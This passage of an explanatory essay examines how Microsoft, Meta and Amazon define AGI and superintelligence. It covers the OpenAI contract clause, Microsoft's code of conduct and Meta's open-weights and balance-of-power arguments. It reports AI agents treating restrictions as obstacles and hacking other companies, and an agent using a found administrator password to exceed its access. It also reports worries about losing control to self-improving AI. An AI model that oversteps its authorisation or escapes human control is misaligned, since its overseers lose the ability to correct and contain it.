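This is also a good description of what Microsoft sells. A bank that wants to run several models and keep its data separate from all of them needs cloud computing, security software and tools for connecting the models to its records. Microsoft can charge for these whichever lab has the best model. In November 2026, Nadella announced an AI Transparency Initiative with more than 40 organisations, including Accenture, Mastercard and Volvo Cars, to develop open standards for tracing what a model did between a request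 and its outcome. The standards would apply to any provider's models, but Microsoft (2026) said it would also build the work into its own Copilot and Foundry products.

The argument can be right even though it serves Microsoft's commercial interests. Many firms would be safer with several suppliers, and Microsoft has an incentive to make that possible. Its commercial motive also explains why Nadella worries more about concentrated control of AI models than of clouds. He wrote that a "handful of entities" cannot be allowed to control frontier AI, but Microsoft would still have a great deal of power in a world with many models and three or four giant clouds.

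### A definition of AGI with money attached

When Nadella dismissed AGI milestones in February 2025, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI still included a long-standing clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), by the software developer Simon Willison, traces the clause through the companies' public statements and press reports. It starts with Microsoft's investment in July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover the cost of computing.

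OpenAI's charter already defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition works as a statement of purpose, but it is hard to use as a trigger in a contract because lawyers would have to settle which work counts as valuable, how much of it is "most", and whether a system that needs occasional help is still highly autonomous. OpenAI had a reason to interpret these terms loosely once its technology became valuable, while Microsoft had a strong reason to insist on a strict reading.

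A 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly defined AGI by profit rather than ability. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison drily asked whether AGI was now whatever could make that much money.

The definition is odd as a description of intelligence because it might include a fairly limited AI with a billion paying customers but would exclude one that made great scientific discoveries and gave them away. It makes more sense as a contract term, because OpenAI could not end Microsoft's rights until its systems could earn enough to pay the early investors, including Microsoft, in full. The reported wording still left room for a dispute. Because it referred to systems with the "ability" to generate the profits, OpenAI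 might have claimed AGI based on a forecast.

The $100 billion definition resembles Nadella's growth test, since both measure AI by economic results. But economic growth includes gains anywhere in the economy, even at companies that only use AI, while the contract counted only OpenAI's profits. A lab could meet the contract's definition by taking business from competitors, without the economy growing any faster.

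In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed the procedure for declaring AGI. OpenAI could still make the declaration, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Until AGI, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights and remain the only cloud provider through which developers reached OpenAI's models. Its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods behind the models, would last until the panel confirmed AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI could no longer decide alone, but the decision was still difficult, and the experts would have known that their answer moved billions of dollars from one company to the other.

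On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were "unchanged". On 27 April, they amended the agreement again. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep paying it the same percentage of revenue through 2030, subject to a total cap, and that the payments would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead, as did Directions on Microsoft (2026).

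OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of the revenue covered by their agreement, according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. The payments stop when they reach a cap, whose size neither company has disclosed. Under the April wording, a technical breakthrough by OpenAI would not end them sooner.

Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, and in exchange it no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns by reselling them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). Amazon's announced plan to invest $50 billion in OpenAI had already strained the exclusive arrangement, and Microsoft had hinted at a dispute over that deal without going to court.

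Over seven years, two of the best-informed companies in the field tried a definition by ability, a definition by profit and a panel of judges, then settled on fixed dates and a cap. This supports Nadella's complaint that declarations of AGI are too easy to manipulate. It is weaker evidence about how near AGI is. Companies that thought AGI was decades away could have left the clause alone, because the licence would have run out before it applied. Somebody evidently thought the risk was worth bargaining over. But investors and cloud customers also like certainty, which would have been reason enough to remove the clause.

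### Humanist superintelligence

The OpenAI contract had also barred Microsoft from doing its own AGI research and capped the computing power it could use to train a model, Fortune (2025) reported. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Suleyman told the magazine. On 6 November 2025, soon after the renegotiation, he announced the MAI Superintelligence Team. Karén Simonyan, Microsoft AI's chief scientist, and other senior researchers moved their attention to the team, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). The timing suggests that the contract was at least part of the reason for Microsoft's earlier reluctance to pursue AGI.

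Suleyman explained the team's purpose the same day in an essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He defines "humanist superintelligence" as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He favours systems built for particular problems, with limits on what they may do without human direction. He rules out an unbounded, highly autonomous system, and one designed to beat all humans at all tasks. He also rejects the idea of a race to AGI, and wants developers to put avoiding harm ahead of accelerating.

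Suleyman's essay gives three examples. He expects medical superintelligence within the next few years and cheap, abundant renewable energy before 2040, with AI helping to design batteries, manage power grids and perhaps make fusion work. He also wants everyone to have access to an AI companion that helps them learn and get things done. He links these examples to Nadella's growth test, writing that when Nadella talks of raising global growth to 10%, he means AI as "the next phase" of human invention.

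Microsoft has some evidence for the medical example. By its own figures, its MAI-DxO system solved 85% of the diagnostic case challenges published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved about 20% at best and ordered more expensive tests. But the cases are chosen for their difficulty and come already written up, whereas a family doctor has to find the relevant facts by talking to a patient who may be frightened or forgetful. The result is good evidence that the system can solve hard diagnostic puzzles, but much weaker evidence that it is superhuman at medicine as a whole.

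Suleyman argues that specialised systems like this are easier to align and contain, and in a limited sense he is probably right, because a program that can only read scans cannot plan a cyberattack. But MAI-DxO is an "orchestrator", software that coordinates AI models as they work through a case, and the skills those models use to reason about a patient are useful for many other tasks. The companion is even harder to fit into the plan, because an assistant that helps anybody with anything, from algebra to a family quarrel, is about as general as a product can be.

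The models the team has built since also look fairly general. TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first* describes seven new models that Microsoft presented at its Build conference in 2026. Several handle images, voice or transcription. Others write code, and MAI-Thinking-1 is Microsoft's first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem in steps before answering. By October the company had trained the large base model that Suleyman compared favourably with OpenAI's. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*, he told Business Insider that self-sufficiency required Microsoft to train frontier models "of all scales". Microsoft seems to train a general model and then restrict each product made from it. If so, the safety comes from the restrictions, and the underlying model is the same kind that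 its rivals build.

Suleyman writes that no developer or safety researcher he has met has a reassuring answer to how to guarantee that superintelligence is safe. Every lab and government would have to keep containing and aligning a system that keeps improving itself, forever. He also admits that less safe designs might develop faster, which would put companies that hold back at a disadvantage. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

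Suleyman promises a subordinate AI that "can't open a Pandora's Box", but he has just explained that nobody knows how to make such a system, so the essay's most confident passages are hard to accept. He uses "humanist superintelligence" partly for a design preference, specialised systems with little autonomy, and partly for any superintelligence that turns out well. Only the design preference can guide an engineer, because every lab hopes its system will serve humanity.

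The person who shared the essay on the forum LessWrong, in a post also titled *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, found it "quite shocking" to see such a text from Microsoft and thought it was an honest attempt to face the problem. They also expected others to accuse Suleyman of safety-washing, which means talking about safety to improve a company's image. Microsoft's conduct over the following year partly supports both views. The company wrote detailed rules for its models, which goes beyond image-making, but it also kept training larger models before it had the answer that Suleyman said was missing.

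### The Code of Conduct

Microsoft AI published those rules in draft on 14 September 2026 as the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026). Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the document is 37 pages long. Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models. Microsoft plans to use it in training, so it is more like a manual for the model than a policy for employees. It accompanies the company's other policies, including the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities.

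According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the Code takes priority over all other instructions, followed by the policies of the operator (the organisation that deploys the model) and then the user's requests. Operators and users can adjust a great deal, but they cannot switch off two groups of rules.

"Absolute Constraints" forbid help with terrorism, persecution, large-scale manipulation, mass surveillance of civilians, child sexual exploitation, offensive cyber operations, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For less extreme requests, the model has to weigh how likely, severe and reversible the harm is against the downside of refusing someone with a legitimate purpose. The model may help with authorised defensive security work. For example, a bank's security team could ask it to analyse malware or write an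 exploit to test the bank's own server.

"Human Control Requirements" concern the model's own behaviour. The model must accept interruption, correction and shutdown. It may not set its own goals, gain extra access, get around restrictions or hide its actions from auditors, and it must stop when its authorisation expires. For example, suppose an agent has permission to reorganise a company's files until six o'clock and finds an administrator's password that would let it finish in time. Under the Code, it may not use the password, and it must stop at six even though the job is unfinished.

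These rules respond to a weakness of AI agents, which can treat a restriction as an obstacle to completing their task. The Hugging Face attack two months earlier had shown this danger in practice. The rules also narrow the idea of humanist superintelligence. Suleyman's essay combined limits on how many domains a system covers and on how much it does without human direction. The rules that press accounts describe address autonomy and harmful uses, but none limits how general or capable a model may become.

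Training a model on a written rule makes it more likely to follow the rule, but even clear wording does not guarantee that it will. Only tests can establish how often the model breaks the rule when the task is long and nobody seems to be watching. Microsoft promises such tests, including red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It also concedes that some authorised users in national security, public safety and research may need abilities that the ordinary settings do not provide. The value of the constraints will depend heavily on who gets access to those abilities and who checks what they do with them.

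Microsoft gave the public six weeks, until late October, to comment on its new code of conduct. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* lists some of the questions Microsoft asked, such as how to make "human flourishing" more concrete and where the language was "too loose to evaluate". Microsoft said it would publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and use it to guide models from 2027. Press coverage up to mid-November mentions neither a revised text nor a summary of the responses, so it is too early to tell whether the comments changed anything.

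Microsoft wrote that recent hacking by AI agents proved there was "no time to waste", but it had not trained any of its current models on the Code. In October 2026, its newest base model was already in post-training, the stage that shapes how a model behaves. The model could reach customers before the final rules take effect, unless Microsoft delays it or retrains it later.

The draft Code's position on AI consciousness seems unlikely to change. The Code describes Microsoft's AI as "not conscious", rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights, and forbids them to claim feelings or legal personhood. Anthropic, by contrast, calls itself "deeply uncertain" about the moral status of its model, Claude. Microsoft concedes that the science is unsettled, but argues that models trained to imitate consciousness would be harder to control. Suleyman criticised Anthropic on this point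 in a September essay and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026), defended his position again on 1 November, after the consultation had closed. He worries that a model trained on speculation about its inner life will persuade millions of users that it deserves rights, and perhaps start to believe it too.

The rule has a drawback that Suleyman does not address in his argument. If Microsoft trains a model to deny that it is conscious, the denial is not evidence about whether it is, just as a claim to feelings is weak evidence if the model was trained to explore them. Researchers would have to look for other evidence, inside the model or in its behaviour. This matters because Suleyman's most drastic public commitment depends on recognising consciousness. He wrote that if it began to emerge in training, he would call on everyone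 to stop developing AI until they could design it out, but he has not said what evidence would persuade him that this had happened.

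## What does Meta mean by personal superintelligence?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, uses "personal superintelligence" to mean an AI agent with more than human ability that knows one person well and works towards that person's goals. He wants to make superintelligence safe by giving it to everyone, which is almost the opposite of Suleyman's plan to keep it within limits. Zuckerberg adopted the phrase in 2025. Until then, Meta's best-known scientist had publicly argued that the kind of model behind today's chatbots would never reach human level.

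### LeCun's doubts and the case for open weights

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who founded Facebook's AI research lab in 2013, argued that language models learn to predict text, and that text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching the world. He thought these models had no understanding of physical cause and effect, no lasting memory and little ability to plan. He wanted to build "world models" instead, which learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next.

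Zuckerberg made his main case for open weights in July 2024, in a letter released with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. He argued that companies would want to own and adapt their models, just as many came to prefer the open operating system Linux to closed versions of Unix. Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's AI the way it depended on Apple's phones. It earned its money from advertising, so giving models away cost it little. On safety, he argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep small bad actors in check.

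These two positions supported each other, because if language models were not on the way to human-level intelligence, there was less to fear from letting anyone download one. But Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta would stop releasing weights if a model's abilities ever made releasing them irresponsible.

### What changed in 2025

On 30 June 2025, Zuckerberg moved all of Meta's AI work into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He told staff that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that Meta would start research on models meant to reach the frontier "in the next year or so", according to Quartz's *Meta restructures AI teams to focus on superintelligence*. He chose Alexandr Wang to lead the labs. Wang had founded Scale AI, a data-labelling company in which Meta had just invested $14.3 billion. Meta also recruited from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic,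 and reportedly offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million.

A month later Zuckerberg published a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He claimed that others in the industry wanted to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output". He said Meta would instead give superintelligence to individuals, partly through glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears.

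Zuckerberg also warned in the letter that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In 2024 he had presented openness mainly as a source of safety, but now he was also considering its risks. Meta's next generation of models was closed. According to Griffin and Wagner's *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, Meta began to favour proprietary models it could charge for. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) attributes the change to Meta having fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Both motives may have contributed, since Meta had just spent billions on researchers and so had a new reason to sell what they made.

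LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta at the end of the year. He wanted to pursue world models at his own start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence, while Meta was investing in language models. He had reportedly also been answering to Wang since the reorganisation. LeCun was the most senior person at Meta who disputed that its main line of research led to superintelligence.

### A superintelligence that plans weddings

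Zuckerberg uses the phrase for very different things. He expects superintelligence to discover drugs and to let a handful of people run a large company. He also describes his own agent, which plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake at weekends and orders the ingredients.

*Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta's 12 October announcement of its two strongest models, calls them "a major leap toward personal superintelligence". The demonstrations include everyday tasks such as a wedding seating chart, personalised gifts and an insurance claim. The main new features are Active Memory, which carries details about the user from one conversation to the next, and Active Focus, which keeps the model working on a long task when its first attempt fails. Wang said his team had built a "Personal Superintelligence Index" to measure what makes a model useful as a personal agent, according to The Indian Express'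 *What is the ‘Muse Wonder’ model*.

A good human secretary also remembers allergies and finishes what they start, so a model could be very useful in these ways without being superintelligent in the ordinary sense. It is easy to argue for giving everyone a better assistant, but much harder to argue for giving everyone real superintelligence. Zuckerberg's argument about safety depends on the second claim.

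The word "personal" also refers to whom the agent serves. Zuckerberg defines alignment as helping people achieve their own goals, not Meta's, and promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what a user tells the agent. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) points out that Meta's existing policies let it train on nearly every interaction with its assistant, although it recently added an incognito mode. Sceptics quoted in The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test* see the pitch as new branding for the old business of attention and advertising. A working private mode would be a good answer to them, but it would also make it harder for Meta to notice a user who was planning an attack, and Zuckerberg wants labs to help the police identify such people.

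### The balance-of-power argument

On 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg set out his reasoning in a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He had previewed it two weeks earlier in the *Wall Street Journal*, where he wrote that the defining question was who would have access to superintelligence, as the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reports. He told Axios that he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks that others discuss. His argument runs roughly as follows:

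1. People's values conflict, so no single AI could be aligned with everyone.
2. Any person, company, government or AI that alone held superintelligence would therefore use it in ways that left others worse off.
3. When many people hold comparable power, they check one another, as competitors do in markets and democracies.
4. Giving everyone superintelligence would spread power in this way.
5. The police, the armed forces and other defenders would still have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models.
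6. Wide access is therefore the safest course, and limits on what individuals can do with AI are dangerous in themselves.

He concludes that the most dangerous thing a lab can do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself. Most safety researchers would call withholding a model the cautious choice when it has dangerous abilities.

The first two premises are strong, and many people who otherwise disagree with Zuckerberg share his fear of concentrated power. But the first premise supports a weaker conclusion than he needs. He mentions a model that refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school because it considered standardised testing unethical. Although people disagree about standardised tests, almost everyone agrees that an AI shouldn't help start a pandemic. Developers can build in rules that nearly everyone accepts without settling the disputed questions.

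The fourth premise is weaker. Zuckerberg asks readers to imagine that only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, who could win even bad cases. If everyone had one, he argues, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Under Meta's plan, however, everyone gets a free version and those who want more computing power bid for it in an auction. A landlord could then buy a thousand times as much legal reasoning as a tenant on the free plan, and would probably still win even though both had a superintelligent lawyer.

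*Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026) makes the same objection about the companies themselves, arguing that wide access to models will not spread power while a few companies own the computers that run them. Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026). Zuckerberg answers that Meta will build enough capacity for everybody, which would increase the supply but leave Meta in charge of it.

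Zuckerberg does apply the principle to Meta in one respect. The company's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This is better than leaving the decision to him alone, but he controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors.

### Does the argument work for hackers?

Zuckerberg's best example is cybersecurity. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system. If everyone had one, he writes, system owners would use theirs to find and fix weaknesses, making all systems more secure than they are today.

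The argument holds where AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers. A single fix for a software flaw protects every computer that installs it. If the developers of a popular web server fix all hundred flaws that an AI can find and send out the update, a criminal who runs the same AI on the updated software a week later finds nothing. Zuckerberg expects defenders to win for good once AI makes most of the world's code verifiably secure. He adds that companies dealing with the Hugging Face attack relied on open models to patch their systems.

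Timing matters even here, because the criminal may run the AI first, or the owner may be a hospital that cannot take its scanners offline for an update. Zuckerberg partly recognises this problem. He wants labs to give the government intermediate training checkpoints, which are early versions of a model still in training, so that it can strengthen critical systems before the public gets the finished model. The proposal is sensible, but it relies on giving defenders a head start, during which the government has an ability that everyone else lacks. His fifth premise also relies on unequal access, because defenders keep order by having more computing power and better models.

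The argument fails when one attacker can do harm that no number of defenders can undo. Although a bank can restore its records from a backup, nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading between people. Even a billion households with excellent AI doctors would still have to wait for somebody to make and deliver a vaccine.

Wider access makes this problem worse. If each of a billion users independently had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of releasing such a virus, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 63%. The inputs are invented, but the calculation shows why a risk that is negligible for any one person may not be negligible across a billion people. Yank-Jacobs writes that Zuckerberg would give "something like a machine god" to the good, the evil and the ambivalent.

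Zuckerberg is more tentative about biology than about hacking. He notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is no money in it. If harmful examples begin to appear, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy". The historical record is evidence about motives, but it is weaker evidence about a world where AI makes expertise widely available, since a shortage of skilled people may be one reason attacks have been rare. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind rule out waiting for examples of the gravest harms. Waiting works especially badly for open-weight models, because Meta cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

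His better proposal is to control the production and distribution of dangerous materials. That could work even if everybody knew how to misuse them. But it would work because a government restricted what people could obtain, and would depend little on a balance of power between individuals.

### What critics make of it

Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. He doubts that people would be directing these systems at all. After AI models, including one of Meta's, hacked other companies, he asked why Meta thought that "they — or anyone — could control something exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*. He wants governments to pause advanced AI development and to favour tools that people can control.

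The newspaper printed no reply from Meta, but the essay contains a partial answer. Zuckerberg argues that people will not trust an agent with their private affairs if it acts against their interests. He concludes that if billions of people come to use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will by then have solved alignment with individuals' interests.

This is the least convincing step in the essay. Billions of people use social media, but that doesn't prove that the feeds serve their interests. Mass use would be a good test of how an agent books flights or handles email, but a poor test of how a much more capable system behaves in unfamiliar situations, which is Aguirre's concern. And agents can only check one another on people's behalf if each is already under its owner's control.

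Other critics accept part of the argument. Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important, partly because defenders need it to protect systems such as voting machines. But Lane told the Inquirer that Meta alone would benefit if everyone ended up using its models, even fully open ones. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, objects that Zuckerberg offers a false choice between an elite that controls superintelligence and a company that hands it to everyone. Governments could also regulate high-risk uses, require independent audits or make companies pay for the harm their products cause. The last of these should be acceptable to Zuckerberg, since he cited legal liability in September as a reason to trust the labs.

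The Week's *Meta* quotes one of his defenders, Adam Thierer, who wrote in *National Review* that the optimism was refreshing and that society should allow experiments and deal with problems as they arise. That is reasonable advice for harms that people can repair afterwards.

### Open weights again, for some models

Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on the day Zuckerberg published the essay. It has 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and Meta compressed it to under 20 gigabytes so it can run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics chip. Anyone may download, modify and use it under a permissive licence, but Meta did not release everything that went into making it, so "open weights" describes it better than "open source". Zuckerberg also promised to release the weights of a larger model, Muse Spark 1.2, soon afterwards.

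Meta's practical reason was that a local model works without an internet connection, according to Business Today's *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer, a lightweight AI model*. Zuckerberg also gave political reasons. He argues that open models prevent centralisation and become safer as more people find and fix their flaws. He expects open models to make up a large share of AI use worldwide and does not want China to supply them. He opposes a ban on foreign open models and would rather relax the American rules on training data. He also defends distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from its own larger model, but American officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission.

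In August the columnist Dave Lee claimed that Meta lacked an all-powerful closed model only because it had "failed to build a competitive one", The Week reports. Two months later Meta said it had built a competitive closed model, Muse Wonder. It launched the model through a paid interface for developers and reserved the stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, for subscribers to its coding tool. ABC Money's *Meta Muse Wonder models launch to challenge OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cautions that Meta's claims to match its rivals came from its own tests.

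This fits Lee's view better than it fits the essay. Zuckerberg broke no promise, because he had said only that Meta would release "some" open models. A paid service also spreads the use of a model quite widely, but Meta can still raise the price, change the model or cut a customer off, and Zuckerberg's argument was about who holds power. Meta's policy in late 2026 is to give away smaller or older models and sell access to the best one. That may well be prudent, because of the same biological risks that weaken his argument.

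### "Superintelligence is arriving"

On 22 November 2026, Wang published a much darker post on X. A mathematician at Anthropic had just claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, using the company's model Claude. Mathematicians were still examining the proof, but The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* cites a *Scientific American* report that independent experts considered it almost certainly valid.

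Wang wrote that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis, so models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of it and to improve themselves. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes him as saying that they still lack "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

The inference is too quick because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, whereas a researcher with an idea for training a better model has to try it on expensive chips and wait. Wang lists experimentation among the remaining gaps but treats it as a detail. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the need for know-how and experimentation makes progress slow. If the proof holds, it counts against LeCun's doubts about reasoning, but it has little bearing on his claim that such models do not understand the physical world.

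Wang then wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field, according to TheWrap. He criticised colleagues in the industry for the "lazy thinking" that superintelligence is inevitable and that only its safety remains to be solved. He wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, and that avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". He did not say whether Meta was on that path. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces his second post, from the next day, in which he said he was proud of Meta's safety work, including its months-long delay of the Muse agent, and cited Zuckerberg's call for labs to devote most of their computing power to serving people.

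### Do Zuckerberg and Wang agree?

In September 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that one of the best ways to develop AI safely was to commit "the significant majority" of computing power to people, "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement". Wang agreed, calling that race "one of the riskiest pathways" to losing control, according to Asianet Newsable's *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*.

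The commitment is vague. A significant majority could mean 60% or 95%, and in November Wang said "the vast majority". Neither man said how an outsider could check the figure, or whether training the next Muse model counts as serving people. The commitment also suits Meta, which needs a lot of computing power to run agents for billions of users anyway.

Meta also does not rule out self-improving AI. In the August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that any lab that does not devote substantial computing power to self-improvement will fall behind, so Meta must allocate enough "to remain competitive". His remedy is to keep most computing power for serving people, but he also suggested that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. If Meta gave such a system 10% of its computers and left the other 90% as they were, the 10% would do about eleven times as much work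 as all the computers serving people. Keeping most of the computers for people would protect them only if the improvements were much smaller than that, or if Meta passed them on to users straight away.

The two men differ over what would keep people in control. Zuckerberg relies on billions of people and their agents checking one another. He writes that letting an AI direct its own goals is "not inherently harmful by itself" as long as the overall balance favours people. Wang doubts that humanity could control a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than itself. If he is right, giving everyone such a system would not help, because the owners would not be directing their systems. The two might still partly agree, since Wang uses the word "unconstrained" and a cap on computing power is a constraint, but he does not qualify his doubt about far superior systems in this way.

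Zuckerberg and Wang also seem to disagree about coordination. In the September post, Zuckerberg argued that each lab has its own reasons to train models no faster than is safe, and can act on them alone. *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the post with some scorn. ABC Money reports that in October Zuckerberg again rejected a coordinated slowdown. Wang wants the whole industry to change course. Each lab could in principle do so separately, but probably would not, because on Zuckerberg's own account of self-improvement, the first lab to hold back would expect to lose.

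## How do Amazon, Apple and Nvidia describe advanced AI?

Amazon, Apple and Nvidia all train AI models, but none depends on having the best model. Amazon rents out computers, Apple sells phones, and Nvidia sells chips to most of the leading labs. Their leaders say much less about superintelligence than Zuckerberg or Suleyman do, and when they call AI historic they usually mean its effect on business. But Amazon named a division "AGI", and Nvidia's chief executive has said that AGI is already here.

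### Jassy's letters to shareholders

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has made increasingly large claims about AI in his annual letters. In April 2023 he wrote that language models and generative AI would be "a big deal" for customers, shareholders and Amazon, according to Axios' *Amazon CEO* (2023). A year later, Quartz reported, he thought generative AI might be the largest technological change since the cloud, "and perhaps since the Internet". In 2025 he called it a "once-in-a-lifetime reinvention of everything we know". In his April 2026 letter, he compared AI to electricity, which most people in 1882 saw only as a better way to light a room. He wrote that electricity took 40 years to reorganise factories and homes, and that AI "appears to be moving ten times faster".

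Taken literally, that means four years, and since Jassy starts counting at ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the reorganisation should be nearly finished. But Jassy himself said in an October 2026 interview on The a16z Show, a venture capital firm's podcast, that most companies had yet to build AI deeply into their core systems. He saw the price of inference (running a trained model) as the main obstacle and said it would have to fall by another factor of ten, according to Huxiu's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026). His evidence for the speed of AI is mostly about access, such as ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish such access from real use, and Jassy's account of his own customers is closer to their view than his letter is.

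In the April letter, Jassy asks whether AI is overhyped, whether there is a bubble and whether the returns will be good. He answers "no, no, and yes". The passages on AI that Amazon published from his 2025 and 2026 letters don't mention AGI, superintelligence or any danger from AI. This is partly because the letters are written for investors, who care about returns. But Jassy also said on the podcast that cybersecurity was a more pressing concern than stranger scenarios in which AI destroys humanity.

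Jassy also expects six to eight models to compete, rather than one lab to win. "There is not one tool to rule the world," he said at Harvard Business School in September 2026, according to Harvard Gazette's *Dumbest question is the one you never ask, says Amazon CEO* (2026). He said most sophisticated AI applications already use several models.

This would suit Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, very well. AWS sells access to many companies' models through a service called Bedrock, and a single dominant lab could dictate terms to it. Jassy's forecast is still reasonable because customers do mix models today, but it depends on no lab using self-improving AI to get so far ahead that the others stop mattering. Wang at Meta takes that possibility seriously, and Jassy's evidence about present customers can't rule it out.

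### The memo on jobs

In a June 2025 memo to staff, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI "the most transformative technology since the Internet" and predicted that there would be billions of AI agents, "across every company and in every imaginable field". He wrote that Amazon would need fewer people for some jobs and more for others, and that he expected its corporate workforce to shrink overall in the next few years. He also described agents as teammates that would make jobs "even more exciting and fun".

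Amazon then cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in two rounds, in October 2025 and January 2026. Jassy told analysts after the first round that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now", and blamed excess layers of management. That explanation and the memo's forecast can both be accurate, since the forecast was about the next few years. The cuts are therefore poor evidence of what AI could do in 2025.

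By October 2026 he had a more specific example. Six engineers had rewritten Bedrock's core inference engine in 76 days, a job that he said would once have taken 40 people a year. By that estimate, they used about one-thirtieth of the labour. A chief executive naturally picks his best example, so this one is weak evidence about the average project. Amazon is also hiring 11,000 interns and junior staff, and Matt Garman, who runs AWS, argues that junior employees are as necessary as ever, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*.

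### Is AGI a goal or a department at Amazon?

Amazon set up its Artificial General Intelligence organisation in 2023. Mint's *Amazon layoffs*, citing Business Insider, reports that Jassy had pushed for the company to compete at the cutting edge of research, and that six new groups soon followed. He put Rohit Prasad, formerly head scientist of the Alexa voice assistant, in charge of the organisation. Fortune (2025) describes a scramble after ChatGPT to build a competitive language model that could revive Alexa, and says former Alexa executives filled nearly all the organisation's leading posts.

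The organisation produced Nova, a family of models for text, images, video and speech. Its staff described their work much as other product teams would. Rahul Gupta, who led its work on responsible AI, said responsibility was "baked into the product design from day one", according to the University of Washington's *Building trust into AI*. The name was useful in recruitment. The organisation also had separate job grades and pay from the rest of Amazon so that it could compete for researchers.

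One part of Amazon, its AGI Lab, treated AGI as a goal. Amazon formed the lab in San Francisco in 2024, after hiring most of the founders of the start-up Adept. The lab spoke of "useful general intelligence", and its head, David Luan, defined AGI as a model that could help a person do anything they wanted to do on a computer. This definition is narrower than Hassabis's because it doesn't require physical skills or original scientific ideas. It is still demanding, and the word "useful" ties it to work that a customer would pay for.

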